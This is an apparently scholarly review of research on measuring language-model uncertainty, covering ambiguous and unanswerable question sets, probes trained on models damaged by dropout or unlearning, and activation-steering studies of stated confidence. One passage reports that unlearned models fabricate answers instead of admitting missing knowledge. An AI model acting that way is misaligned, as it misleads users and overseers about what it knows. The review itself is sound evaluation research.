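Even a test with both parts covers only one reason for doubt. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, varied the reason while keeping the topic and format much the same. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, so any doubt comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. Another accepts any of several answers. The third leaves out a detail, for example by asking about "those tournaments" instead of naming them.

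They tested many ways of estimating uncertainty on three open models. Their main measure starts with all the answers, discards the least confident ones step by step, and tracks the quality of the rest. With $A$ for the area under the resulting curve,

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average.

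No method was best in every case. On questions with a single answer, the best methods combined the model's probabilities with agreement among repeated answers. On questions with several right answers, probabilities alone could do better. When ambiguous questions were included, stated confidence ranked first among the method families for the largest model and second for another. Every family's scores tracked correctness most closely when the model's lack of knowledge was the only source of uncertainty.

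If a question has $N$ equally good answers and the model knows them all, it may give each a probability of $1/N$. If the question asks for a desert animal and has five such answers, "camel" would get 20%. A method based on probability or agreement would score that as serious doubt, even though the model knows that camels live in the desert. The sampling check for faithfulness would mark a confident "camel" as unfaithful for the same reason.

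Stated confidence may have succeeded on ambiguous questions because of how the test was built and scored. Goloburda and colleagues mixed these questions with clear ones and counted a direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong. The models almost always answered directly, so a method could score well just by giving low confidence to vague wording, without estimating whether the model knew the answers to the clear questions. Success on this mixture would give an evaluator little reason to trust stated confidence on an open conjecture, which may be clearly worded.

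### Misleading passages and wrong options

Adding material to a question can raise a model's confidence when that confidence should fall. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, gave three open models the same questions with no passage, with a correct passage, and with a passage that a language model had rewritten to include plausible falsehoods. They sampled 15 answers to each question under each condition. They then selected the questions that a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly got wrong with the false one.

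The models had answered these questions correctly without help, so they had evidence of a conflict, yet their measured uncertainty went down. The measure uses the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words and treats high scores as strong evidence. Measured uncertainty also went down when a correct passage turned wrong answers into right ones. The measure therefore seems to reflect whether the passage contains an answer to copy, rather than whether that answer is true.

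Low uncertainty is fine if the user wants to know what the passage claims, but it is a serious error if the user wants to know who won the election. This is a common danger for systems that answer from search results. Zhou and colleagues also found that probes on internal activations mostly beat direct uncertainty scores at spotting wrong answers. But that comparison used ordinary questions without added passages, so it doesn't show that a probe would catch an error caused by a false passage. They also didn't ask the models to state their confidence, and stated confidence might have behaved differently.

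Unlike removing information, listing distractors alongside the right answer can make questions easier. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked nine models factual questions, first without answer options and then with the right answer listed beside three plausible wrong ones. The idea came from psychological findings that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. On a hard set of questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 8.5% to 47.4% and its calibration error fell from 0.750 to 0.320.

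Most of this large improvement came from the questions getting easier, not from better judgment by the model. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. By that calculation, GPT-4o-mini's mean confidence was roughly 83% without the options and 79% with them, so its confidence hardly changed while its accuracy rose closer to it.

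On an easier set, GPT-4o's calibration error rose slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated its confidence, but overconfidence can account for at most 0.045 of the 0.083, because the model was wrong on only 4.5% of those questions. The rest must come from answers on which it was too cautious.

### Cues that give planted questions away

A more basic objection to all these tests is that someone has to write the unanswerable questions, and their wording may contain cues that set them apart from answerable ones. A model could learn to lower its confidence when it detects those cues, without estimating whether it can answer.

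For SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang had crowdworkers write over 50,000 questions that a passage seems to answer but doesn't, because earlier unanswerable questions had been too easy to spot (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2018). This worked at first, and a strong system that scored 86% on the old version scored only 66% on the new one. But a 2019 analysis by Mark Yatskar, summarised in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024), found that the new questions were generally easy to detect as unanswerable. Many had false premises or strayed off topic, and some were "entity salads", which combine names from the passage in ways it doesn't support.

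*Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) compares SQuAD 2.0, for which crowdworkers wrote unanswerable questions, with questions that people asked because they wanted to know the answer. A model given only the question could classify it as answerable or unanswerable with 63% accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 and over 70% on two sets of natural questions, which suggests that the wording of the planted questions contained fewer clues. With the passage as well, accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 rose to almost 95%, because the planted questions didn't match their passages. Natural questions are often partly answerable, which makes them harder to classify even with the passage.

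Natural unanswerable questions also contain cues, such as "which of the following" with no options listed, but these differ from the cues in deliberately altered questions. Learning to spot a jumble of unrelated entities doesn't help a model with a real user's partly answerable question.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify unanswerable questions using only the word counts of each question. They tested it on two datasets that mix answerable questions with ones nobody can answer, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it. The classifier separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.94. One of these datasets is also in AbstentionBench. The datasets' creators had taken the answerable questions from quiz-like sources and written the unanswerable ones separately, so the classifier could tell them apart by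 genre alone. Models' good results on questions with no known answer may therefore depend heavily on style.

On SUM, where each unanswerable problem is a light edit of an answerable one, the same classifier scored 0.24. That is below chance, probably because its training data often included a nearly identical problem with the opposite label. A probe on one model's activations scored 0.87 on SUM, so it must use something beyond vocabulary. This supports the finding that models detect that information is missing.

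But the signal a probe uses may be specific to one kind of unanswerable question. Across six models, probes transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems with missing information (0.77 to 0.97) and between two sets of passages with missing information (0.77 to 0.90). Earlier work, including *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023), had already found such transfer between reading tests. Probes trained on one of the sets of questions that nobody can answer were close to useless on SUM (0.46 to 0.57). Genre cues may partly explain this. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that word counts could predict, transfer to SUM improved in every model, to between 0.53 and 0.80. Given these mixed results, they reasonably leave open whether models represent the two kinds of doubt separately.

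Changing the format was also enough to make the probes unreliable. In one set of conversations, the user revealed the facts of a problem one message at a time, and the probe had to detect when the model had enough information to answer. Probes trained on single questions classified the information as sufficient one or two messages too early in at least 74% of conversations.

Ranking questions by answerability is also different from setting the right confidence level. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) argues that when a signal seems to transfer poorly, the signal is often sound but the cutoff between "answerable" and "unanswerable" is wrong. Kamiński and colleagues similarly found that, for two models, a probe carried over from other datasets flagged at least 94% of the mathematics problems and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions, yet usually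 still ranked the questions within each set better than chance. An evaluator can repair the cutoff with some labelled examples from the new set, but open conjectures have no such labels. Planted questions may therefore be a better test of whether a model's confidence will rank real unknowns sensibly than of whether answers given at 70% confidence will be right 70% of the time.

### Matched pairs

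One way to address the objection about cues is to compare each damaged question with its own original. If the two differ by a single deletion, they share their topic, style and difficulty, so a model can't tell them apart by genre. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) makes this comparison with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives some sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver must work out the rules and translate new sentences. The examples are supposed to contain everything the solver needs.

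For each example $j$, they compute a Question Damage Score:

$$D_Q(j) = \text{number of questions that need a word found only in example } j$$

In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti*, meaning "is". Two of the questions need it, so that example has a score of 2. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example has a score above zero. The other seven repeat enough information that no single deletion makes a question unanswerable. The researchers made one version of each puzzle without its highest-scoring example and another without a random one. They told three models to rely only on the puzzle and to write "N/A" where it gave too little information.

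| Model | Score on original | Score after targeted deletion | New abstentions, random deletion | New abstentions, targeted deletion | Damaged puzzles it judged unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.6% | 0 | 0 | 23 of 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 29.3% | 10 | 11 | 28 of 46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 66.2% | 0 | 2 | 33 of 46 |

The scores fell only a little, partly because one deletion usually spoils only some of a puzzle's questions. The abstentions are more informative. GPT-5.4 never abstained because of a deletion, and Claude did so about as often after a random deletion as after a targeted one. Yet each model recognised at least half of the damage when the researchers showed it the original puzzle, the answers and the damaged version, and asked whether the answers still followed. As with SUM, models could often identify a gap when asked about it directly,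 but rarely acted on it while solving the problem.

Pairing rules out the explanation that the damaged puzzles looked like a different kind of question, but it doesn't remove every cue. After the deletion, *hoti* appears in a question and nowhere in the examples, and a model could learn to write "N/A" whenever that happens. In these puzzles, an undefined word is a good reason for doubt, so puzzles of this kind can't show whether a model is uncertain or only responding to the cue. The same rule would be little help with open conjectures, which seldom contain undefined words.

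The random deletions are also a weak control, because a randomly chosen example may be essential. Deleting an example with a score of zero would be better, since confidence should not change.

The labels are also uncertain, because the score treats words as indivisible, while a solver might piece together a missing word from parts that appear elsewhere. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge this and contrast their puzzles with artificial arithmetic problems, in which a program lays out every step, so a deletion provably breaks the solution. The labels for those problems are certain, but the problems are further from anything people ask.

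In 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini did at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90%. Some of this may be luck, since each model tried each version only once, and a deletion often leaves most of the questions intact. But the olympiad had published these puzzles, so Gemini may also have learned some of the answers, or something about the languages, in training. In that case, high confidence after a deletion could be entirely justified, and the evaluator would be wrong to mark it down. Newly written puzzles in invented languages would avoid this problem.

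## Models made ignorant on purpose

Deleting part of a puzzle creates no uncertainty if the model learned the answer in training. An evaluator can instead leave the question intact and damage the model so that it fails questions it used to answer correctly. The resulting uncertainty should be epistemic, since the question still has one answer and the undamaged model can give it. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, by Sophia Hager, Simon Zeng and Nicholas Andrews, directly tests whether this artificial uncertainty resembles real uncertainty.

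Their practical aim was to avoid needing hard questions, which are scarce and costly. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost around $120,000 to write. A probe needs examples of both right and wrong answers to learn to tell them apart. If the model is right about nearly everything, the probe learns to give everything a high score.

### From a damaged model to an intact one

Hager and colleagues collected 1,000 easy multiple-choice questions on science or common sense, keeping only those that a smaller Llama model had answered correctly. The three models they studied, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, each answered more than 90% correctly. The researchers then damaged each model by dropout or by unlearning.

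Dropout sets a random share of a model's activations to zero while the model runs. They applied it to the attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, at rates between 10% and 16%. Unlearning changes the model's weights instead. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely, and gradient ascent, the form of unlearning they chose, takes its steps in the opposite direction:

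$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \lambda\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell(\theta_t; x, y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\lambda$ for the size of the step, and $\ell$ for the model's error on a question $x$ with correct answer $y$. They did this with about 11,700 science questions and stopped early to keep the model close to the original. They did not do it with the common-sense questions, so the probe also had some confident, correct answers to learn from.

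Next they trained a probe on the damaged model's activations to predict whether its answers were right. They then applied the probe to the undamaged model as it answered hard questions, 198 from GPQA and the rest from the science part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a widely used exam. The probe had not been trained on any hard questions or on the undamaged model's activations. If artificial uncertainty looked nothing like real uncertainty inside the model, the probe's scores should be useless.

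For comparison, they trained a base probe on the same easy questions with the undamaged model. They trained two versions of every probe, one reading the activations just before the model answers and one just after. Three models, two exams and two versions make 12 settings.

### Better calibrated, but no better at ranking

Dropout gave a better Brier score than the base probe in 11 of the 12 settings, and unlearning did so in 10. The table shows the six settings in which the probe used activations from after the answer. The "constant" column is calculated from the accuracies for a later comparison.

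| Exam and model | Accuracy | Brier, base | Brier, unlearning | Brier, dropout | Brier, constant | AUROC, base | AUROC, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama | 24.7% | 0.494 | 0.320 | 0.227 | 0.186 | 0.685 | 0.624 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | 55.1% | 0.396 | 0.323 | 0.292 | 0.247 | 0.591 | 0.574 |
| GPQA, Gemma | 32.3% | 0.598 | 0.330 | 0.531 | 0.219 | 0.486 | 0.529 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama | 36.6% | 0.423 | 0.281 | 0.219 | 0.232 | 0.741 | 0.708 |
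| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | 68.0% | 0.265 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.218 | 0.683 | 0.655 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma | 52.6% | 0.387 | 0.269 | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.732 | 0.694 |

For Llama on GPQA, dropout brought the probe's scores much closer to the model's real success rate. The Brier score fell from 0.494 to 0.227, and the calibration error fell from 0.551 to 0.179. But the scores separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones slightly less well, with the AUROC falling from 0.685 to 0.624.

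Splitting up the Brier score shows how both can happen. Let $f$ be the probe's scores, $m$ their average, $y$ the outcomes (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and $p$ the model's accuracy. Then

$$\text{Brier} = p(1-p) + (m-p)^2 + \text{Var}(f) - 2\,\text{Cov}(f,y)$$

The term $p(1-p)$ depends only on the share of answers that are right, and $(m-p)^2$ penalises scores that are too high or too low on average. Varying the scores from answer to answer adds $\text{Var}(f)$, so it lowers the total penalty only if higher scores go with right answers often enough for the covariance term to exceed $\text{Var}(f)$.

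In the version that reads the activations before Llama answers, almost the whole improvement on GPQA comes from $(m-p)^2$. If the base probe was overconfident throughout, its calibration error of 0.728 implies an average score of 97.5%. Giving every question that score would produce a Brier score of 0.716, and the probe got 0.719. On the same assumption, the dropout probe averaged about 52%. Giving every question 52% would produce a Brier score of 0.262, and the probe got 0.267. So the dropout probe did better because it had learned to give lower scores, and the variation in those scores didn't help. This isn't very surprising, because a damaged model gets more easy questions wrong, so a probe trained on it learns that errors are common.

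Across all 12 settings, dropout lowered the AUROC in the six where the base probe had scored 0.59 or more, and raised it in the six where the base probe was close to chance, though never above 0.6. Some of this is probably regression to the mean. Llama got only about 49 GPQA questions right, which gives an AUROC on that exam a standard error of roughly 0.05, so any single fall there is weak evidence that dropout made the ranking worse.

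Hager and colleagues also see this, and compare their method to recalibrating a model's scores after the fact, except that theirs doesn't need hard questions with known answers. Someone with a hundred open conjectures would therefore get a more realistic average confidence, but no better idea of which conjectures to believe.

### A single number as a rival

The easiest way to get a realistic average confidence is to give every answer the same confidence. The best constant is the accuracy $p$, which gives a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, where lower is better. For Llama on GPQA, that is 0.247 × 0.753 = 0.186, better than the dropout probe's 0.227. Across the 12 settings, dropout beats this constant forecast in two, both on MMLU-Pro, and unlearning beats it in one.

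The comparison is harsh because the constant forecaster has to know $p$, which nobody knows for real unknowns. But a forecaster who knows nothing can say 50% every time and score exactly 0.25, and dropout beats that in only four of the 12 settings.

The constant's own weakness is that it gives the same confidence on an easy exam as on a hard one. Hager and colleagues also ran their probes on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, and Llama answers 93% of them correctly. A probe's average score can't differ from the model's accuracy by more than the calibration error. The dropout probe that reads Llama's activations after the answer must therefore have averaged at least 73% on ARC-Easy and at most 43% on GPQA. An exam could take half its questions from each set.

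| Forecast for Llama | Brier, ARC-Easy | Brier, GPQA | Brier, mixed exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probe | 0.064 | 0.494 | 0.279 |
| Dropout probe | 0.099 | 0.227 | 0.163 |
| Best single number for the mixed exam (58.8%) | 0.182 | 0.302 | 0.242 |
| Best number for each set | 0.066 | 0.186 | 0.126 |

Here the dropout probe comfortably beats the single number. By the same calculation across all three models and both versions of the probe, dropout beats it in three of six cases, unlearning in four and the base probe in one. This seems the best evidence in the study that artificial uncertainty has something in common with real uncertainty, though it's less clear what. GPQA's wording is more technical than ARC-Easy's, so a probe that lowered its scores for technical wording would also do well on the mixture. That cue would help less with two conjectures from the same field.

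### Easy questions

Hager and colleagues write that on ARC-Easy, a probe trained with artificial uncertainty matches or outperforms the base probe in every setting. Their figures support this only if one picks the better of dropout and unlearning for each setting after seeing the results. Dropout alone gave both a worse Brier score and a worse calibration error than the base probe in five of the six settings.

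The worst case is Phi-4 when the probe scores it before it answers. The model gets 98% of these questions right, but dropout raised the probe's calibration error from 0.065 to 0.267. That puts the probe's average score between 71% and 75%. A user who relied on it would double-check many correct answers.

Unlearning did better here, matching or beating the base probe in five of six settings. (For Phi-4, the two versions of the unlearning probe have identical figures on all three measures, so one row may be a copying error.) Dropout usually did best on hard questions and worst on easy ones, but an evaluator has to choose a method before knowing how hard the questions will be. The researchers acknowledge that dropout makes calibration somewhat worse on easy data, and they are right that this loss is generally smaller than the gain on hard data. Whether dropout is worth using depends on the mix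 of easy and hard questions that users ask.

### How much damage, and where

The damage must cause enough errors for the probe to learn from without turning the model into a different one. Hager and colleagues compared Llama's activations on GPQA with and without dropout, using a similarity index on which 1 means identical. The index was 0.82 at a dropout rate of 4%, 0.51 at the 16% they used for Llama, and 0.38 at 24%. As they increased the rate, the Brier score on hard questions improved and then got worse. Their explanation is that the probe eventually learns to read activations that the undamaged model never produces.

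They had to find the best rate without any hard questions, so they picked the one at which the probe's scores on easy questions varied most. A probe that gives every question 95% has not learned to detect uncertainty. On held-out GPQA questions, more variation did go with better Brier scores.

Hard questions did, however, play a part in the choice of unlearning method. The researchers chose gradient ascent after comparing several methods on a small Llama model, with half of the questions drawn from GPQA. Gradient ascent cut the calibration error from 0.230 to 0.077, while negative preference optimisation, which limits how far the model can degrade, raised it to 0.266. The finding that unlearning helps therefore applies to gradient ascent, a fairly crude method, and not to unlearning in general.

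Where the damage goes also matters. When the researchers moved Llama's dropout from the attention layers to the MLP layers, which process each word separately, the Brier score on GPQA worsened from 0.267 to 0.550 for the probe that reads activations before the answer. For the probe that reads them after the answer, the difference was small (0.227 against 0.242). They suggest that noise looks more like real doubt if it enters early and the rest of the model then processes it normally. That may be right, but attention and MLP layers alternate all the way through a model like this, so the experiment didn't really compare early damage with late damage.

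The size of the benefit is also rather unstable. In a separate experiment on the probe's training questions, Hager and colleagues again tested Llama on GPQA with easy questions that it answered with 90% accuracy. The dropout probe scored 0.395, although both of its earlier scores were below 0.27. It still beat the base probe, which scored 0.542. When they kept only training questions that the undamaged model had answered correctly, the base probe got much worse, at 0.743, while the dropout probe scored 0.374. They designed the method for this situation, where the probe has no natural errors to learn from, and planting errors gives it a large advantage here.

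### Ambiguous questions as a substitute

Damaging a model takes more work than writing unanswerable questions, so Hager and colleagues tested whether such questions would work just as well. They trained probes on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that labels which questions are ambiguous, and then applied the probes to the same hard exams. The table compares all the probes across the 12 settings.

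| Probe | Better Brier than base | Better AUROC than base | AUROC below 0.5 | Brier better than constant | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | – | 3 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Dropout | 11 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Unlearning | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Ambiguous questions | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.55 |

Training on ambiguity improved the Brier score in eight settings, mostly by lowering the probe's average score. Where the base probe ranked answers usefully, ambiguity training often ruined the ranking. When Llama was probed after answering GPQA questions, the AUROC fell from 0.685 to 0.435. The researchers conclude that telling ambiguous questions from clear ones is too different from telling doubtful answers from confident ones. In these tests, planted aleatoric doubt was not an effective substitute for epistemic doubt.

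The contrast with dropout and unlearning is less sharp than they suggest. They mention three settings in which the ambiguity probe ranked answers worse than chance, but their figures show two for that probe and three for unlearning. *No Answer Needed* (2025), a study of probes that read only the question, notes that a weak signal can give an AUROC slightly below 0.5 because the probe learned from a limited sample. The ambiguity probe also beat dropout in two of Gemma's settings, once by a wide margin (0.257 against 0.585).

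There are good theoretical reasons to expect the failure, though. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give a case like that of the desert animals, in which a model asked for one component of the fire triangle says heat, fuel and oxygen about equally often because it knows all three. A model that divides its answers evenly among three birthplaces for Judi Dench does not know where she was born. In their definition, epistemic uncertainty is the distance between the model's distribution of answers $p$ and the true one $p^*$:

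$$\text{EU} = \text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_i p^*_i \log\frac{p^*_i}{p_i}$$

This is zero in the first example and large in the second, even though $p$ has the same shape in both. They prove that no calculation from $p$ alone can distinguish such cases.

A probe reads activations, so the proof doesn't cover it, but the experiments point the same way. Linear probes that Tomov and colleagues trained to predict epistemic uncertainty ranked questions with a single answer at 0.65 to 0.75, on a scale that works like AUROC. On ambiguous questions they managed 0.56 to 0.65. (The true distributions came from counts of how often facts appear in Wikipedia. On this measure, a model that names Anna more often than Elsa as a princess in *Frozen* counts as partly ignorant, which is debatable.)

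The control also differed in ways other than the kind of doubt. AmbigQA consists of general-knowledge questions without answer options, while the exams were multiple-choice science. Its labels mark ambiguity, while the other probes learned from errors. Probes often transfer poorly even without such differences. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they transfer reasonably well between datasets in one subject but not consistently between subjects, such as from factual knowledge to mathematics. A fairer control would make the original science questions ambiguous and change nothing else.

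The dropout probe still improved Llama's Brier score when the format changed, from 0.499 to 0.237 on 500 competition mathematics problems without answer options. But the AUROC fell again, from 0.767 to 0.687, and a constant forecast would have had a better Brier score of 0.221.

### Traces of the damage

Dropout may change a model's activations in ways that ordinary ignorance does not. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed eight open models two sentences, applied dropout or random noise to the activations for one of them, and asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all eight identified that sentence at least 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. Over a wide range of strengths, the models still answered simple questions about the other sentence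 correctly, so they weren't just drawn to the disturbed one.

For Llama-3.1-8B, that range was a dropout rate of 6% to 46%. Hager and colleagues used 16% on the same model, which is within the range, though they applied it only in the attention layers. Their probe could therefore have learned to recognise how badly the noise had garbled an answer. That would help it predict errors in the damaged model but not in the intact one.

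The results on easy and hard exams suggest that this is not the full explanation, because the probe gave much lower scores on the hard exam even though neither exam involved any dropout. A similar concern applies to unlearning. Since Hager and colleagues made the models forget only science questions, a probe could have learned to give low scores to science questions and high scores to common-sense questions, which would look like success on two hard science exams. But the unlearning probes mostly gave suitably high scores on ARC-Easy, which is also about science.

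A comparison with real errors would be more informative. The study has no probe trained on hard questions that the undamaged model got wrong, so we can't tell how much the artificial version captures of what such a probe would learn. For vitamin D, a set of native sera provided the equivalent comparison.

### A probe's score is not the model's report

All of these scores come from probes. Nobody asked the models how confident they were, and they might have said 95% every time.

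A model can be trained to state what a probe has found. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes models trained to state confidence using labels based on how often their own answers were right. Other models were trained on the same spread of values, reassigned to the questions in the order a probe ranked them. On unfamiliar factual questions, the probe's ordering gave better Brier scores, mostly because the models had learned to report that they didn't know when they never answered a question correctly. The gain depended on the probe's ordering, and dropout and unlearning failed to improve ordering. A model trained on an artificial-uncertainty probe might therefore learn to sound less sure in general without learning when to be unsure.

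Asking the damaged model what it has forgotten is a poor substitute for the probe, because after unlearning, models' answers rarely indicate that anything is missing. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested nine methods for removing hazardous biological knowledge. With one of the most effective, the model refused or expressed uncertainty on 1.4% of questions about the forgotten material, compared with 1.9% before unlearning, and it often made up an answer instead.

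Models that had undergone gradient ascent picked the fifth option on a multiple-choice question about as often when it read "I like the weather in California" as when it read "I don't know", so picking "I don't know" didn't show that they were more honest. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, the models chose "I don't know" about 20% of the time, which is chance. (These models had lost much of their general knowledge, whereas Hager and colleagues used far gentler gradient ascent.) Further training to say "I don't know" raised one model's refusal rate to 63%, but the model stuck to fewer than half of its refusals when asked again.

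An honest-looking drop in confidence would be hard to interpret too, because the model might be reacting to the damage rather than to its missing knowledge. The evidence on whether models can report damage is mixed. Fornasiere and colleagues asked models whether a sentence had been disturbed, and most of the models answered "yes" more often as the disturbance grew. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered single components in eight open models, and their answers to a similar question were no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). The results may differ because Fornasiere and colleagues made a larger change, disturbing every layer over a whole sentence.

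In two of Ferrara's models, a linear probe on the same activations detected the change with 75% and 96% accuracy, so the activations contained information that the models' answers didn't reflect. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence in that answer was lower when Ferrara had altered something, and distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

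## Changing a model's internal confidence to see whether its report follows

An evaluator who damages a model's memory has to guess how the damage changes its internal confidence. A more direct approach is to raise or lower the internal confidence by a chosen amount and check whether the model's reported confidence changes too. The question and the model's knowledge stay the same, so this tests whether the report is faithful to the internal confidence but provides little evidence about calibration.

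### How activation steering works

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer of the model updates these numbers. Particular patterns in them often correlate with properties such as the topic of a sentence or the model's confidence in an answer.

Activation steering adds more of one such pattern. The researcher runs the model on a set of questions, saves the activations at one layer and one token, and picks out a group $H$ of questions on which the model was confident and a group $L$ on which it wasn't. The steering vector is the difference between the two group averages:

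$$\mathbf{v} = \mu(H) - \mu(L)$$

The researcher then gives the model new questions and changes the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at that layer while the model runs:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes toward low confidence. Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (5, 2) in the confident group and (3, 2) in the unsure one. The vector is the difference, (2, 0). With $\alpha = 0.5$, adding it changes a new question's activations from (4, 7) to (5, 7). The second number stays the same because its average didn't differ between the groups. Any average difference between the groups goes into the vector, whether or not it has to do with confidence.

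### Steering a model toward and away from abstaining

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used steering to test whether models act on their internal confidence. They gave several models hard factual questions with four options each, in four phases:

- In phase 1, the model had to pick an option. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to that option, which they had rescaled to improve its calibration. They also asked separately for a stated confidence.
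- In phase 2, the model could choose a fifth option, which was to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.
- In phase 3, the researchers repeated phase 2 on one model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, while steering it.
- In phase 4, they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%.

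In phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, up from 63.7% on the full set. Its phase 1 probabilities were a far better predictor of abstention than question difficulty was, but they left most of the variation unexplained (a pseudo-R² of about 0.11, where 1 is perfect). In phase 4, it abstained more as the threshold rose, but it followed the instruction loosely. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

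These results are correlations, and phase 3 was meant to show cause and effect. Kumaran and colleagues took questions that Gemma had answered correctly and ranked them by

$$m = p_{\text{best}} - p_{\text{abstain}}$$

Here $p_{\text{best}}$ is the highest probability that Gemma gave to any of the four answers, and $p_{\text{abstain}}$ is the probability that it gave to abstaining. The researchers chose 25 questions from the top of the ranking and 25 from the bottom. In the top group, $p_{\text{best}}$ averaged 0.64 and $p_{\text{abstain}}$ averaged 0.12. In the bottom group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27, so Gemma had come close to abstaining. The researchers scaled the resulting vector to 3% of the length of the activations, multiplied it by factors between −2 and 2, and tested it on 500 other questions.

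Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. On average over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The change in both directions is important because almost any disturbance might make a model more cautious, but a general disturbance is unlikely to make it answer questions it would otherwise have skipped.

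The extra answers weren't much worse than the others. With the strongest low-confidence push, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. With the strongest high-confidence push, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If it gave the same answers wherever it answered both times, it was right on about 51% of the extra questions. Gemma acts on its internal confidence, but that confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. This fits another of the study's findings, that Gemma's probabilities ranked its right answers above its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.62.

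### How much the mediation analysis adds

Kumaran and colleagues also studied how steering changed abstention, using a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the parts that pass through different intermediate steps. They tested two steps. The first was a shift in confidence, measured as the change in $m$ from the unsteered run. The second was a shift in policy, meaning that the model abstains more or less often at the same confidence. The table gives each effect on the log-odds of abstaining per unit of steering strength. The 39% is calculated from their figures.

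| Path | Effect of steering on the step | Effect of the step on abstention | Effect through this path | Relative to the total (−0.82) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in confidence | 0.11 | −5.15 | −0.55 | 67% |
| Shift in policy | −0.0038 | 56.6 | −0.22 | 26% |
| Neither | – | – | −0.32 | 39% |

The researchers conclude that the shift in confidence was the main mechanism. The percentages add up to 132% because, as they point out, effects on this scale don't simply add together, so 67% doesn't mean two-thirds of the total effect.

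A more serious problem is that the intermediate step and the outcome are almost the same thing. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when $m$ was negative. Finding that steering changes abstention by changing $m$ is therefore nearly circular. Steering does affect abstention, but we learn little from the mediation analysis about how.

In the steering phase, the researchers also measured Gemma's behavior and did not ask how confident it was. The study's best evidence about reports comes from the unsteered models. In all four, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the option probabilities. Its correlation with those probabilities was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence therefore carries some information that the model acts on and that the probabilities lack, although it was worse than the probabilities at distinguishing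 right answers from wrong ones.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, steered the report itself. They gave Gemma a prompt containing, in order, a trivia question, Gemma's own earlier answer, a line break, instructions to rate the answer in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a final colon. Gemma writes the class after the colon.

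The line break is a useful place to intervene because Gemma processes text from left to right, so the activations there can't depend on the instructions that follow. Steering there should change the report if Gemma works out its confidence as soon as it has the answer and stores the result, but not if it works out its confidence only when asked.

The researchers made a vector from 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", all of them correct. Adding the vector at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it, with the strongest effect at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon also changed stated confidence, but at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break or at the colon just before the answer had no effect.

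This order suggests that the model stores a value at the line break and reads it out later. Several other experiments support this:

| What the researchers did | What happened to the report |
|---|---|
| Replaced the answer with an average of other answers, then restored the original activations at the line break | About 24% of the lost confidence returned, against none when they restored the next token instead |
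| Replaced the activations at the line break with those from another question | Confidence moved toward the other question's |
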